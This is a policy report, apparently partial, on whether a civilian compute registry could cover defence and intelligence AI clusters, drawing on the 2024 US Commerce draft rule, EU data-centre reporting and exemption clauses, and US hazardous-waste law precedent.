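# Whether a Civilian Compute Registry Could Cover Defence and Intelligence Agencies

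## What a compute registry records and which clusters defence and intelligence agencies use

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in chips or in operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. A large model needs far more compute than one machine can supply, so companies and governments connect thousands of chips into a cluster that runs as one computer. A compute registry is an official record of the location, size, owner and operator of each large cluster.

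Governments that want to keep track of AI have a practical reason to start with the hardware. Anyone who holds a model file can copy it, whereas a large cluster needs a building and a heavy power supply, and few organisations can pay for one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use clusters, and it is not obvious that the civilian agency that keeps the registry (the registry body) could have any authority over theirs. A defence cluster is a cluster run by, or solely for, a defence or intelligence agency. A mixed-use cluster serves such an agency alongside other customers, which raises the same difficulty in a more complicated form. Governments could leave defence clusters out, register them like any others, or choose between two compromises: the defence side could report a total from its own records, or an independent board could inspect and advise but not give orders.

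### The entry and the three powers

A minimal registry entry would list a cluster's location, size, owner and operator. Size means the number of chips or the peak rate of operations per second. The registry body would also need the speed of the links between machines, because that determines where one cluster ends and the next begins. The owner and operator of an ordinary commercial data centre may well be the same company. For a defence cluster, a contractor can run a building the government owns, or a cloud company can own and run everything while an agency rents it. A useful entry therefore also needs to name the main customer, which is probably the detail an intelligence agency would least want recorded.

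"Jurisdiction" over a cluster can mean several different powers. The weakest is the power to require operators to report certain facts, which the registry body takes largely on trust. A power to inspect lets its officials check those facts by examining the ledgers or the machine hall. A power to give binding orders lets the body make an operator change something, such as a safety practice or the number of machines running. Under external regulation, a separate body sets or enforces the rules and can issue such orders, while under self-regulation the agency that runs a facility also sets and enforces its rules.

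Much of the disagreement depends on which of these powers the registry body would have. A defence minister might be willing to tell a civilian official how many chips the armed forces own while refusing to let that official shut down an intelligence agency's cluster. But a body that can only require reports cannot detect omissions on its own, and an agency with secrets has an obvious motive to leave things out.

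### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The United States came close to a compute registry in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, had to describe their training runs, security and safety tests. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a draft regulation, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Related instruments include a European database of data centres and a 2026 data-centre bill in the US Senate.

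BIS's draft covers any set of machines "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Transitive connection means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins A to C. An operator could not avoid the threshold by calling two halves of one cluster separate clusters, unless it also slowed the link between them. The theoretical maximum depends on hardware specifications, so an idle cluster counts the same as a busy one. A note to the draft counts the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, as two operations. Without that note, a filer could halve a cluster's reported size by counting the step as one operation.

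To get a feel for the threshold, take a chip in wide use at the time, the Nvidia H100, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and allow 1.4 kilowatts for each chip together with its share of the site's servers, networking and cooling:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

Both inputs are round working figures that do not come from the draft. BIS did not specify a number format, and chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a filer who counted that way would reach the threshold with fewer H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, which also lowers the power figure. The threshold is still high. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which BIS wanted a report on a single training run. When it published the draft, BIS estimated that between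 zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. An agency with 20,000 H100s in one cluster would be at a fifth of the cluster threshold, so it would stay out of the record without an exemption.

Filers would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing relevant activities, including any planned for the following six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the filer would have 30 days to answer. The filer would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify any remaining point. A filer with nothing new to declare would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents.

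As a registry, the draft has two gaps. First, a duty arises when somebody acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster, so BIS would have had to compile the standing total itself. Second, the topics that BIS undertook to ask about all concern models, from the custody of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the results of safety testing. Location and capacity, the main contents of any registry entry, appear only in the executive order behind the draft. BIS could have asked for both, since its list of topics was a minimum.

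BIS based its draft on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry's readiness to supply national defence. The Act lets the president require reports from "any person" and inspect that person's records, "premises or property" where enforcing or administering the Act makes it necessary. The draft would therefore have let BIS require reports, and the Act gave it a power to inspect, although BIS wrote no inspection procedure. Nothing in the draft would have let BIS tell a cluster's owner how to run it.

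#### Whether federal agencies fell under it

The duty to report applied to every "covered U.S. person". BIS defined the term as any US citizen or lawful permanent resident, any entity organised under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it, and any person located in the country. The definition does not mention federal agencies.

The better reading is that an agency running its own cluster did not have to report to BIS, though BIS did not explicitly settle the question. A lawyer could argue that an agency created by an Act of Congress is an entity organised under US law, but that argument looks weak in context. BIS described every organisation it expected to hear from as a well-resourced technology company. Its definition of "company" covers academic institutions and research centres but does not mention government departments. BIS also invoked an authority for studies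 of the industrial base.

Contractors are different. A corporation that runs a government laboratory is plainly an entity organised under US law, and so is a cloud company that owns a data centre for classified work. BIS wrote no exemption for classified work. The cloud company would have come into possession of its cluster in the ordinary sense. The laboratory contractor's case is arguable, because the government owns the machines and the contractor only runs them, but possession does not require ownership. The 2024 wording would therefore have covered some defence clusters because private firms run them, but not those that agencies run themselves, an odd boundary that seems unintended.

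The reporting system was also unsuitable for classified information. BIS planned to protect what it received as business information, under a section of the Defense Production Act that forbids publication unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defence. That protects companies from commercial rivals, but it does not make it lawful to send classified information to an ordinary email inbox. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it.

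The draft also offers no precedent for a registry that covers defence clusters, which would require the armed forces to report to a civilian bureau. Under the draft, a civilian bureau would have collected information from industry for the defence side. BIS carries out its industrial surveys at the request of other parts of government, and it lists the Defense Department and the armed services among them. It said it wanted the AI data because the defence industrial base would need reliable models.

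#### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A later order, whose text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, required officials to review every action taken under the revoked one. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or a notice withdrawing the draft. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act for this purpose, along with the order's thresholds, but did not change the Act itself.

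Before that, BIS had collected one round of answers through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The quarterly reports were meant to update those answers.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is the order that came closest to replacing the scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed several bodies to develop a voluntary framework under which AI companies disclose their models, but it does not require licensing. The bodies drafting the framework include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency. The framework applies to models and does not cover clusters.

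### Who owns and runs defence compute

Some defence compute sits on sites that an agency owns and staffs itself. These are the clearest examples of defence clusters, and outsiders probably know the least about them. The government owns the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories but contractors run them, so the staff are private employees doing public and often secret work. A cloud company can also set aside a region of its service for classified use. The region is a group of data centres accredited to hold secret material and cut off from the company's ordinary customers. The company owns the chips, and the agency buys time on them.

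Under BIS's definition, a classified region with no fast link to the rest of the company's machines is a separate cluster, so only its own chips count towards the 10²⁰ threshold. If a company's commercial machines were far over the threshold but its classified ones were under it, BIS would learn only about the commercial ones.

Defence agencies appear to be relying more on company-owned clusters. In 2026 the Pentagon completed agreements that open classified military environments to eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and a start-up, Reflection AI. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide computing environments as well as models, which lets the Pentagon work inside existing secure clouds "rather than building new infrastructure from scratch". TechSpot gave no capacity figures, so the share of defence compute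 on company-owned hardware is unknown. Each cluster that the Pentagon rents rather than builds has a private owner, whom a civilian registry body could approach without first establishing authority over the armed forces.

A record of machines would reveal little about their use. According to the same reporting, the agreements followed a contract dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models had been among the few available in classified settings. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, effectively cut off its systems and sped up its efforts to bring in other vendors. None of this would necessarily have changed a registry entry, because the chips could stay where they were while the models on them changed. Several of the vendors have also ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses of their technology, but a count of chips could not show whether those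 limits were being followed.

The Pentagon also wants AI models trained on classified material. Until now, the models on its classified systems could use such material to answer questions but could not learn from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review account, based on one unnamed defence official, that the department is discussing secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models. The training data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Officials would first test the models on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, then bring a copy of the model and the secret data together in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

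If this goes ahead, defence use will include the activity BIS had in mind, because BIS counted fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new material) as training. A fine-tuning run would very likely stay far below 10²⁶ operations, so it would not be reportable. The cluster could be, because its size is measured by the machines' maximum computing capacity, whatever job they are running. It is unclear from the official's account who would own the accredited data centres, and under wording like that of 2024, ownership could determine whether anybody had to report them.

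### Whether anyone in government counts it now

The closest thing to a federal count came with the Genesis Mission, President Trump's November 2025 programme to apply AI to scientific research. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the order directed the Energy Department to identify federal computing assets that could support the programme, including national laboratory supercomputers and cloud-based environments for AI training. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives the energy secretary 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform on at least one scientific challenge.

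For this inventory, the Energy Department had to find machines that researchers could use, so it has no reason to list a cluster that an intelligence agency would never share. The government is also surveying its own holdings, with no outside body checking the list. Still, the inventory shows that a president can order a survey of federal compute without new legislation. The Energy Department is also a civilian department that already oversees the weapons laboratories.

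On 29 September 2026 the president signed two orders on AI, and neither appears to require any count of government compute. The first, Executive Order 14434, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text, which consists of that instruction, a legal definition taken from existing statute and a 60-day deadline for proposing a new definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged.

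The second order sets up America.gov, a single website for federal services, and requires agencies to supply usage and performance data on public services with more than 100,000 users a year. Neither of two published summaries mentions compute, and they differ slightly on the defence exemption. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) says the order excludes services provided by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the intelligence agencies, whereas ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) says it exempts only their "national security-sensitive services". On the narrower wording, a routine military service could still fall under the order. Drafters of a registry would face the same choice between exempting an agency by name and exempting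 only its sensitive work. Six AI and chip companies also signed a White House accord that day on internal controls and audits, which the National Law Review describes as voluntary and without penalties.

Outsiders can learn less about the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office since it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Its head said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. By late November the office's website listed only him and his deputy, where earlier versions had named more officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence work. A programme director's name would reveal much less than a cluster's address and capacity. The refusal may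 only reflect a reorganisation in progress, but for now a registry body could not fill in the "operator" field for the office's systems from public sources.

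## The view that defence clusters should stay outside a civilian registry

Leaving defence clusters out of the registry is the simplest way to settle the question of jurisdiction. Supporters of this view argue that the clusters are already supervised through a line of authority that runs from their operators up to a defence minister or a president, and that a civilian registry body would interfere with it. Lawmakers have often taken the same view in related areas. European and American rules on AI, computer security, nuclear energy and data centres all exclude defence to some degree, although they draw the boundary in different places and leave the agencies with different duties.

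### Command, accountability and speed

In the United States, the argument starts from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. On this view, an agency that trains a model for choosing targets is preparing a weapon, so decisions about how many chips to run, where to put them and when to switch them on are military decisions. If a registry body could order the operator to stop a training run, the operator would have two superiors, one of them outside the chain of command.

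This argument is strong against binding orders but weak against a duty to report, because a count of chips does not direct anybody to do anything. Its strength also depends on where the registry body sits in government. BIS answers to the commerce secretary, who works for the president, so a president who disliked a demand from BIS could tell the secretary to withdraw it. An independent commission would raise the problem more sharply because the president would have less control over it. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and it would be hard to describe a law requiring them to report their compute as an attempt to command them. Supporters can still argue that Congress ought to leave the decision to the president, and some statutes come close to that by letting the president exempt a named facility for a limited time.

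The democratic argument applies in any country with an elected government. A defence minister answers to parliament for what the armed forces do and can lose office over it. Members of defence and intelligence committees can question officials in private and refuse them money. A registry official has no electoral mandate, and voters could not remove one who insisted on an inspection that led to a leak. Supporters therefore argue that exclusion protects civilian control of the military by keeping decisions with elected civilians.

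Leaving oversight of defence clusters to the minister and the committees only works if they know what they are supervising. A committee that approves a large sum for cloud services may never learn how many chips it pays for. The minister may not have a total either, because one ministry can hold machines in many branches and rent more from several companies. Supporters of exclusion have to assume that someone on the defence side is counting the machines and enforcing rules on their use. The long record of self-regulation in the US nuclear weapons complex tests that assumption.

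Supporters also worry that registration would slow agencies down in a crisis, when one might need to join two clusters, take over capacity from a cloud company or move a model to another site within hours. They do not want a commander to wait for a civilian official to approve a form. Whether anyone would have to wait depends on the registry's design. The 2024 Commerce draft would have required companies to file once a quarter, and Europe's data-centre database takes one report a year, covering the previous calendar year. Neither scheme requires operators to get permission before making changes. However, the Commerce draft also covered activities planned for the next six months, and an agency preparing an operation has more reason than a company to keep its plans secret. A registry that recorded only installed machines would largely avoid this problem.

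The most practical fear is that a registry would be a list of targets. An adversary can already find many large clusters, because a site that draws 140 MW needs substations and cooling plant that are visible from above. But the adversary has no reliable way to tell which of several hundred such sites matter. A file listing each cluster's size, operator and main customer would show which ones do, and a foreign intelligence service would need to steal it only once. How far careful handling could reduce this danger is a separate question from who should have authority.

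Supporters have a further argument in Europe. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU-wide registry that required entries from a French intelligence agency would be open to challenge, however carefully the EU protected the data. This is a good reason to leave defence clusters out of an EU registry, but it does not apply to a national one, because the article does not stop France from giving one of its own civilian agencies the same power.

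### How five legal texts word the exclusion

All five texts base their criteria on the purpose of an activity or machine, not on who owns the equipment. Two also require that the activity or machine have no other purpose.

The broadest exclusion came from a court ruling on a treaty that has no general exemption for the armed forces. The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which set up a European community for nuclear energy, requires member states to send the European Commission general data on any plan for disposing of radioactive waste. When the United Kingdom dismantled Jason, a small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, the Commission argued that the British government had to send it those data. In April 2005 the European Court of Justice disagreed, holding in Case C-61/03 that the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy, so the British government had no duty to report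 on the waste. The judges added that the Community might still act to protect public health under its other powers.

The case shows that a compute registry law may not cover the armed forces if it does not mention them. The Commerce draft did not mention federal agencies, so it would have been open to the same dispute, although an American judge would have approached it under different rules.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(2) lets a state leave out activities that protect its national security interests. The exclusion again depends on purpose, does not require exclusive use, and applies whether an agency or its contractor does the work. The excluded activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency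 therefore still has duties about its conduct, but none to report to a civilian body. A separate paragraph places national defence outside the convention, so this requirement does not apply to the armed forces.

The EU AI Act, also of 2024, puts duties on the companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever the type of organisation. A company that supplies a system only to an army has no duties under the Act for that system, but if it also sells the system to a hospital, the Act applies to the civilian use. An agency using an excluded system has no duties under the Act for it, though national law still binds the agency. The Act regulates AI systems and models, so it would not register any cluster. If a registry adopted the same exclusive-use test,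 clusters used only for defence would stay out and mixed-use clusters would have to register.

US information-security law divides oversight of federal computer systems by function. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security supervise the security of most systems, while defence and intelligence officials oversee "national security systems". A system can qualify as one because it holds classified information or because of its function, such as intelligence work, commanding forces or operating as part of a weapon. Routine payroll software does not qualify merely because the Pentagon runs it, but a contractor's system can qualify if it performs such a function for an agency.

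Of the five exclusions, this one leaves the agency with the most duties. The agency head must still protect the system and arrange a yearly evaluation, but also chooses the evaluator. Federal law separately requires each agency head to keep an inventory of major information systems, including national security systems. The inventory lists systems and would not include a chip count, but it shows that Congress could exempt an agency from civilian supervision and still require it to keep a list.

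The fifth text comes closest to a compute registry because it covers data centres. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), on energy efficiency, requires operators of larger data centres to report on them each year. Paragraph 2 exempts centres "used for" defence and civil protection, or "providing their services exclusively" to that end, regardless of who owns them. Because civil protection means emergency and disaster work, the exemption extends beyond the armed forces.

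It is unclear how much of the sentence "exclusively" applies to. It clearly covers centres that provide services, so a company that rents space to both a defence ministry and a bank has to report. It may not cover centres "used for" defence. If it doesn't, an army's own data centre would be exempt even if it also did some civilian work, but if it does, that centre would have to report. This could matter a good deal for a military site that lends spare capacity to university researchers.

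Article 12 requires very little where the defence exemption applies. Paragraph 4 has no defence exception, but it only requires member states to encourage owners of centres of 1 MW or more to consider a code of good practice on energy use. Article 12 also does not require exempt operators to notify anyone that they are relying on the exemption, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt centre from one whose operator has ignored the law.

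The Commission has since reworked the clause in a regulation that will give data centres sustainability ratings. In a draft registered in March 2026, as summarised by the law firm Philip Lee, the exemption covers centres that support the defence and civil protection "of a Member State", regardless of which EU country hosts them. A French military data centre in Germany would therefore be exempt. A centre in Germany that served only American forces might not be, since the United States is not a member state, though the drafters may not have intended that result. The exemption remained in a July draft, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The Commission published the regulation on 21 September, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object to it but could not amend it.

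### What the European database holds

Data reported under Article 12 goes into a European database run by the Commission, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Reporting is required from 500 kW of installed IT power, which is the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment. At roughly 1.4 kW for an H100 and its share of the site's power, 500 kW corresponds to about 360 chips, or somewhat more if cooling is left out, as it is in the European measure. An agency's cluster of 20,000 H100s, too small to be covered by the Commerce draft, would be far over this threshold, and only the defence exemption would keep it out of the database.

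The *Energy Efficiency Directive* guide from EUDCA, a trade association for data-centre operators, explains that member states may lower the 500 kW threshold in national law but not raise it. Germany has lowered its threshold to 300 kW.

Each report gives the centre's name, municipality, type and opening month, the names and contact details of its owner and operator, and its installed power, floor area and energy use over the year. This is most of what a minimal compute registry would record, apart from the number of chips. The report does not name customers. The operator files it even where customers own the machines, as in a colocation centre, which rents out space, power and cooling. A ministry that rents a few racks in such a building does not make the whole building a defence centre, so the operator's power figure already includes what the ministry's servers need but does not show it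 separately. The European reports therefore probably cover some defence compute that the Commission cannot identify.

#### Who can see an entry

Whether a registry could serve as a target list depends partly on what it makes public. According to EUDCA, the directive requires operators to publish the name, owner, operator and municipality of each data centre, but the 2024 delegated regulation makes every individual entry confidential and allows only national and EU totals to be published. EUDCA says the two texts contradict each other and prefers the regulation's confidential approach.

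Companies sought that confidentiality for commercial reasons. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same article early in 2024, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The rating regulation has already narrowed this protection. The database is to generate a public label for each reporting centre by 15 August 2027, and the information on the label will no longer be confidential.

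Campaigners want the remaining figures too. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (30 September 2026) explains that the investigative newsroom has taken the Commission before the body that oversees a treaty on public access to environmental information. The newsroom wants the public to see how much power and water each site uses.

A supporter of exclusion could argue that a defence agency that had entered its data centres in 2024, relying on the promise of confidentiality, would have seen the Commission loosen that promise within about two and a half years, and would now have to follow a legal case over the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because the database exists partly to inform the public about energy use, which a security registry would not. The labels also show efficiency grades, which are a poor guide to a centre's size.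 But a legislature can change a registry's purpose as easily as its publication rules, and an agency cannot take back an address it has handed over.

#### How complete it is

The database is far from complete, even for the civilian centres that have to report. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, examined the first round of reports, which covered 2023. It found entries for 770 of an estimated 2,199 centres, or 35%. Germany accounted for 335 of them, 73% of its estimated total. In Ireland, which has a large data-centre industry for its size, 18 of an estimated 123 centres reported, and in Sweden 7 of an estimated 103 did. The study had no usable figures from six countries: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia had sent data on three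 centres, but only as ranges, which the study excluded.

Even the 35% is probably too high. The researchers kept the German centres that reported only because of Germany's lower threshold, which inflates the number of reports. They also estimated the total partly from a commercial directory, which will miss some sites because listing is voluntary. Operators of secret facilities are very unlikely to be in it, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about defence.

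The numbers that did arrive contain obvious errors. The average centre reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power, against a median of 1,287 kW. If all 770 had supplied that figure, they would together have had:

770 × 17.075 MW ≈ 13,100 MW, or 13.1 GW

Yet Aaj News' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the capacity of all EU data centres in 2025 at 12 GW. The average energy use of 19.8 million kWh a year does not fit either, because it means the average centre would have run at full power for only about 1,160 of the year's 8,760 hours. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts would be enough to produce this result. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* says some centres even reported that their computers used more electricity than the whole building.

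Later rounds seem to have brought some growth without solving these problems. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the second round, covering 2024, as compromised by concerns over confidentiality. Commercial operators also seem reluctant to fill in an official form when they are unsure who will read it.

Electricity use gives another measure of the database's coverage. According to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, a Greek report that relays Politico, the Commission's data show 20.7 TWh of consumption for 2025, up 26% on the year before. That implies about 16 TWh for 2024. iEnergeia's *Η Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή ενισχύει την ενεργειακή απόδοση και τη βιωσιμότητα*, also Greek, gives an estimate of about 68 TWh for the EU's data centres that year, so the database would account for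 roughly a quarter of the electricity. The rest is a mixture of small centres, operators who did not report and exempt defence sites, and the published figures do not show how much each group used.

### The gap in the national count

The main objection to excluding defence clusters is that the national total would be too low, and nobody outside the defence side would know by how much. Suppose trade records suggest that a country holds a million AI chips and the registry lists 700,000. Some of the missing 300,000 will be in clusters below the threshold or still in warehouses. If the law covers every owner, the rest belong to operators who have broken it, and the registry body can look for them. If the law exempts defence clusters, the registry body cannot tell whether the missing chips belong to an intelligence agency or to a company hiding a large training run. The European clause makes hidden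 clusters even harder to identify, because exempt operators stay silent and a dishonest operator can do the same.

Supporters reply that the registry exists to track private developers, whom no minister commands, and that a government does not need a civilian bureau to learn what its own armed forces possess. If registry officials find an unexplained building, they can ask the defence ministry whether it is a defence site. This is a reasonable answer for single sites, provided that the ministry knows about all its contractors' clusters and is willing to disclose them, but it does little to establish the total. To learn whether 50,000 or 250,000 chips were unaccounted for, the registry body would need a figure from the defence side, and a European-style exclusion does not oblige anyone to supply one.

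Supporters of exclusion can also point out that civilian gaps are already large. In the first European round, about 1,430 centres that researchers expected to report did not. If Europe's armed forces and intelligence agencies had run a hundred exempt centres, a hypothetical figure because no public count exists, those would have made up less than a tenth of the missing entries. But the number of centres is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because one military AI cluster could hold more chips than dozens of small commercial centres. Fines and better forms can also reduce missing civilian reports over time, while an exclusion would leave its gap in place however well the registry worked.

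A further problem for supporters is that exclusion hides the total amount of defence compute only while the civilian count is poor. If trade records give a good figure for all the chips in a country, and the registry gives a good figure for the civilian ones, anybody can subtract one from the other. In the example, once officials had traced the small clusters and the warehouse stock, the rest of the 300,000 would be a fair estimate of defence compute, and a foreign analyst with the same published figures could work it out too. Exclusion would still keep the addresses secret, which is enough for the argument about targets.

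## The view that defence clusters should be registered like any others

If every large cluster had to be registered, whoever ran it, officials could no longer attribute missing chips to exempt defence sites. An army or intelligence agency would file the same entry as a cloud company, by the same deadline, and the registry body could inspect its machines and penalise it for a false entry. Supporters of this view must show that the result would justify the intrusion and that a civilian body can lawfully give orders to the armed forces. American environmental and nuclear regulators already have some authority of this kind, although the president can override it.

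### The case for a single rule

The main reason to register large clusters is that they can produce dangerous models, and some of the most dangerous may come from governments. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to stop it from helping customers break into computer networks, while an intelligence agency may train a model to break into them. Secrecy also removes many of the usual ways of catching mistakes, because outside researchers cannot test the model and employees risk prosecution if they talk about it. On this argument, exempting defence clusters would leave out the ones that most need watching.

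There is no public total for defence compute, so nobody can check from public records how much agencies run, and it may well be far less than the biggest companies do. Listing a cluster would not make it safer, because an entry does not show what the models trained there can do. The risk argument for registration therefore works only if the registry body can inspect and give orders as well as require reports.

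The enforcement argument is stronger because it holds even if defence clusters are harmless. A rule based on size depends only on the hardware, but a defence exemption also requires officials to judge what the machines are for. That can change whenever an operator gives one customer more of them, and officials could often confirm it only by reading classified contracts. Without the exemption, an inspector who finds an unregistered cluster can start investigating without first asking the defence ministry whose it is. Contractors also could not avoid registration by describing a private training run as secret government work.

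However, a single rule would bring classified information into the registry body's files. The body would need staff with security clearance and would probably have to keep defence entries separate from the rest. The same duty to file could therefore apply to everyone, but defence entries would need different handling.

Supporters can point to the presidential exemption as a way to handle emergencies. Several US environmental statutes let the president excuse a named federal facility, usually for a limited time. A permanent exclusion needs no further decision, whereas the president must decide to grant an exemption, and it usually expires. However, presidents have a mixed record of reserving exemptions for emergencies under two environmental statutes.

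### What the AI Now Institute asks for

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation critical of the large AI companies, wants binding federal rules for data centres, but its proposals differ from the view above. Its first preference, in *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, is to keep data centres off federal land, because it sees little justification for giving public land to private technology firms. In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites for data centres and AI infrastructure.

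If Congress will not go that far, AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes a fallback. Public research institutions would own and run every data centre on federal land and use it for public research. Nobody could use the centres to support the defence industry, weapons research or "military expansion", or for several other purposes, including immigration enforcement. The centres would run on renewable energy at all hours, with no diesel backup, and would pay the equivalent of the local taxes from which federal land is exempt. Projects drawing on local aquifers or regional power lines would need local approval. Operators would report monthly to a federal agency with enforcement powers.

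Read literally, these conditions would forbid new defence clusters on federal land, so there would be none there to register. They do not cover a cluster that a cloud company builds on its own land for the Pentagon.

AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes reporting rules for all data-centre projects, with or without federal support, and makes no exception for defence. Before opening, a project would have to disclose in a public database the names of all companies involved, including shell companies, operators or end users, and financiers, along with projections of water use, energy use, emissions and jobs. After opening, it would report actual water and energy use every month and update the list of companies every year. Federal agencies could revoke the permit or operating licence of a project that did not comply.

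The list has no field for chips or computing capacity, so the database would not be a compute registry. It would still reveal a good deal about a defence cluster. At the earlier working figure of 1.4 kW for each H100, a cluster of 20,000 at full load would use:

20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28 MW

28 MW × 730 hours ≈ 20,400 MWh a month

Anyone who saw 20,400 MWh in the database could infer a cluster of roughly 20,000 H100s, or a larger one running below full load. The institute designed its rules to hold companies accountable for their use of water, power and land, and it offers no procedure for classified sites, so its support for binding rules does little to show how a civilian body would handle a military entry.

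The institute does identify one of the legal problems, that federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting. It notes that Congress can waive that immunity if it does so clearly, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

### How hazardous-waste law came to cover the armed forces

A state that wanted to register federal clusters would have to overcome sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can regulate or fine the federal government without its consent. A federal registry body would face a different problem, because it would be giving orders to another part of the executive branch, and the president supervises both. Hazardous waste law has had to deal with both problems.

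Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, anyone who disposes of hazardous waste needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a civilian regulator, or from a state whose programme the EPA has approved. The section on federal facilities, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, covers every department and agency in all three branches of the federal government that controls a waste site or does anything that produces waste for disposal, and it has no exclusion for the armed forces. These bodies must follow federal, state and local requirements, including those on permits and reporting, "in the same manner, and to the same extent, as any person".

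Two further duties make the Act a fairly close model for a registry. Each federal agency must compile an inventory of its sites that hold, or have ever held, hazardous waste, and send it to the EPA, which must also inspect the sites. *Kasza v. Browner* (Rymer, 1998), an appeal court opinion, explains that the public is entitled to see both the inventory and the inspection report. This system lets the regulator check military sites for itself, unlike the European database of data centres, which relies on what operators choose to send.

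#### Department of Energy v. Ohio

The 1976 wording left some doubt about what a regulator could do to an agency that broke the rules. In 1986 Ohio sued the Energy Department over its uranium processing plant at Fernald, which was operating without the hazardous-waste permit it needed. The two sides settled almost everything, including the sum the department would pay if the courts found it liable for fines for past violations. The courts had only to decide whether Congress had allowed such fines against the federal government.

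The case depended on the difference between coercive and punitive fines. A coercive fine forces somebody to obey a court order and stops when they obey, while a punitive fine punishes a past violation. The department conceded that it needed permits like any other polluter and that courts could impose coercive fines on it. It claimed immunity only from punitive fines.

The lower courts disagreed about which sections of the hazardous-waste and clean-water Acts allowed punitive fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Act did. Justice Souter's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the rule that Congress can waive the government's immunity only unequivocally and that courts read any waiver narrowly.

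Ohio relied partly on the sections that let private citizens sue polluters. These sections count the United States as a "person" who can be sued, and they incorporate the Acts' penalty provisions, which apply to "persons". However, the definition of "person" that governs the penalty provisions excludes the United States. Souter concluded that the broader definition determined only who could be sued, so a citizen could sue a federal agency and obtain coercive fines but not punitive ones.

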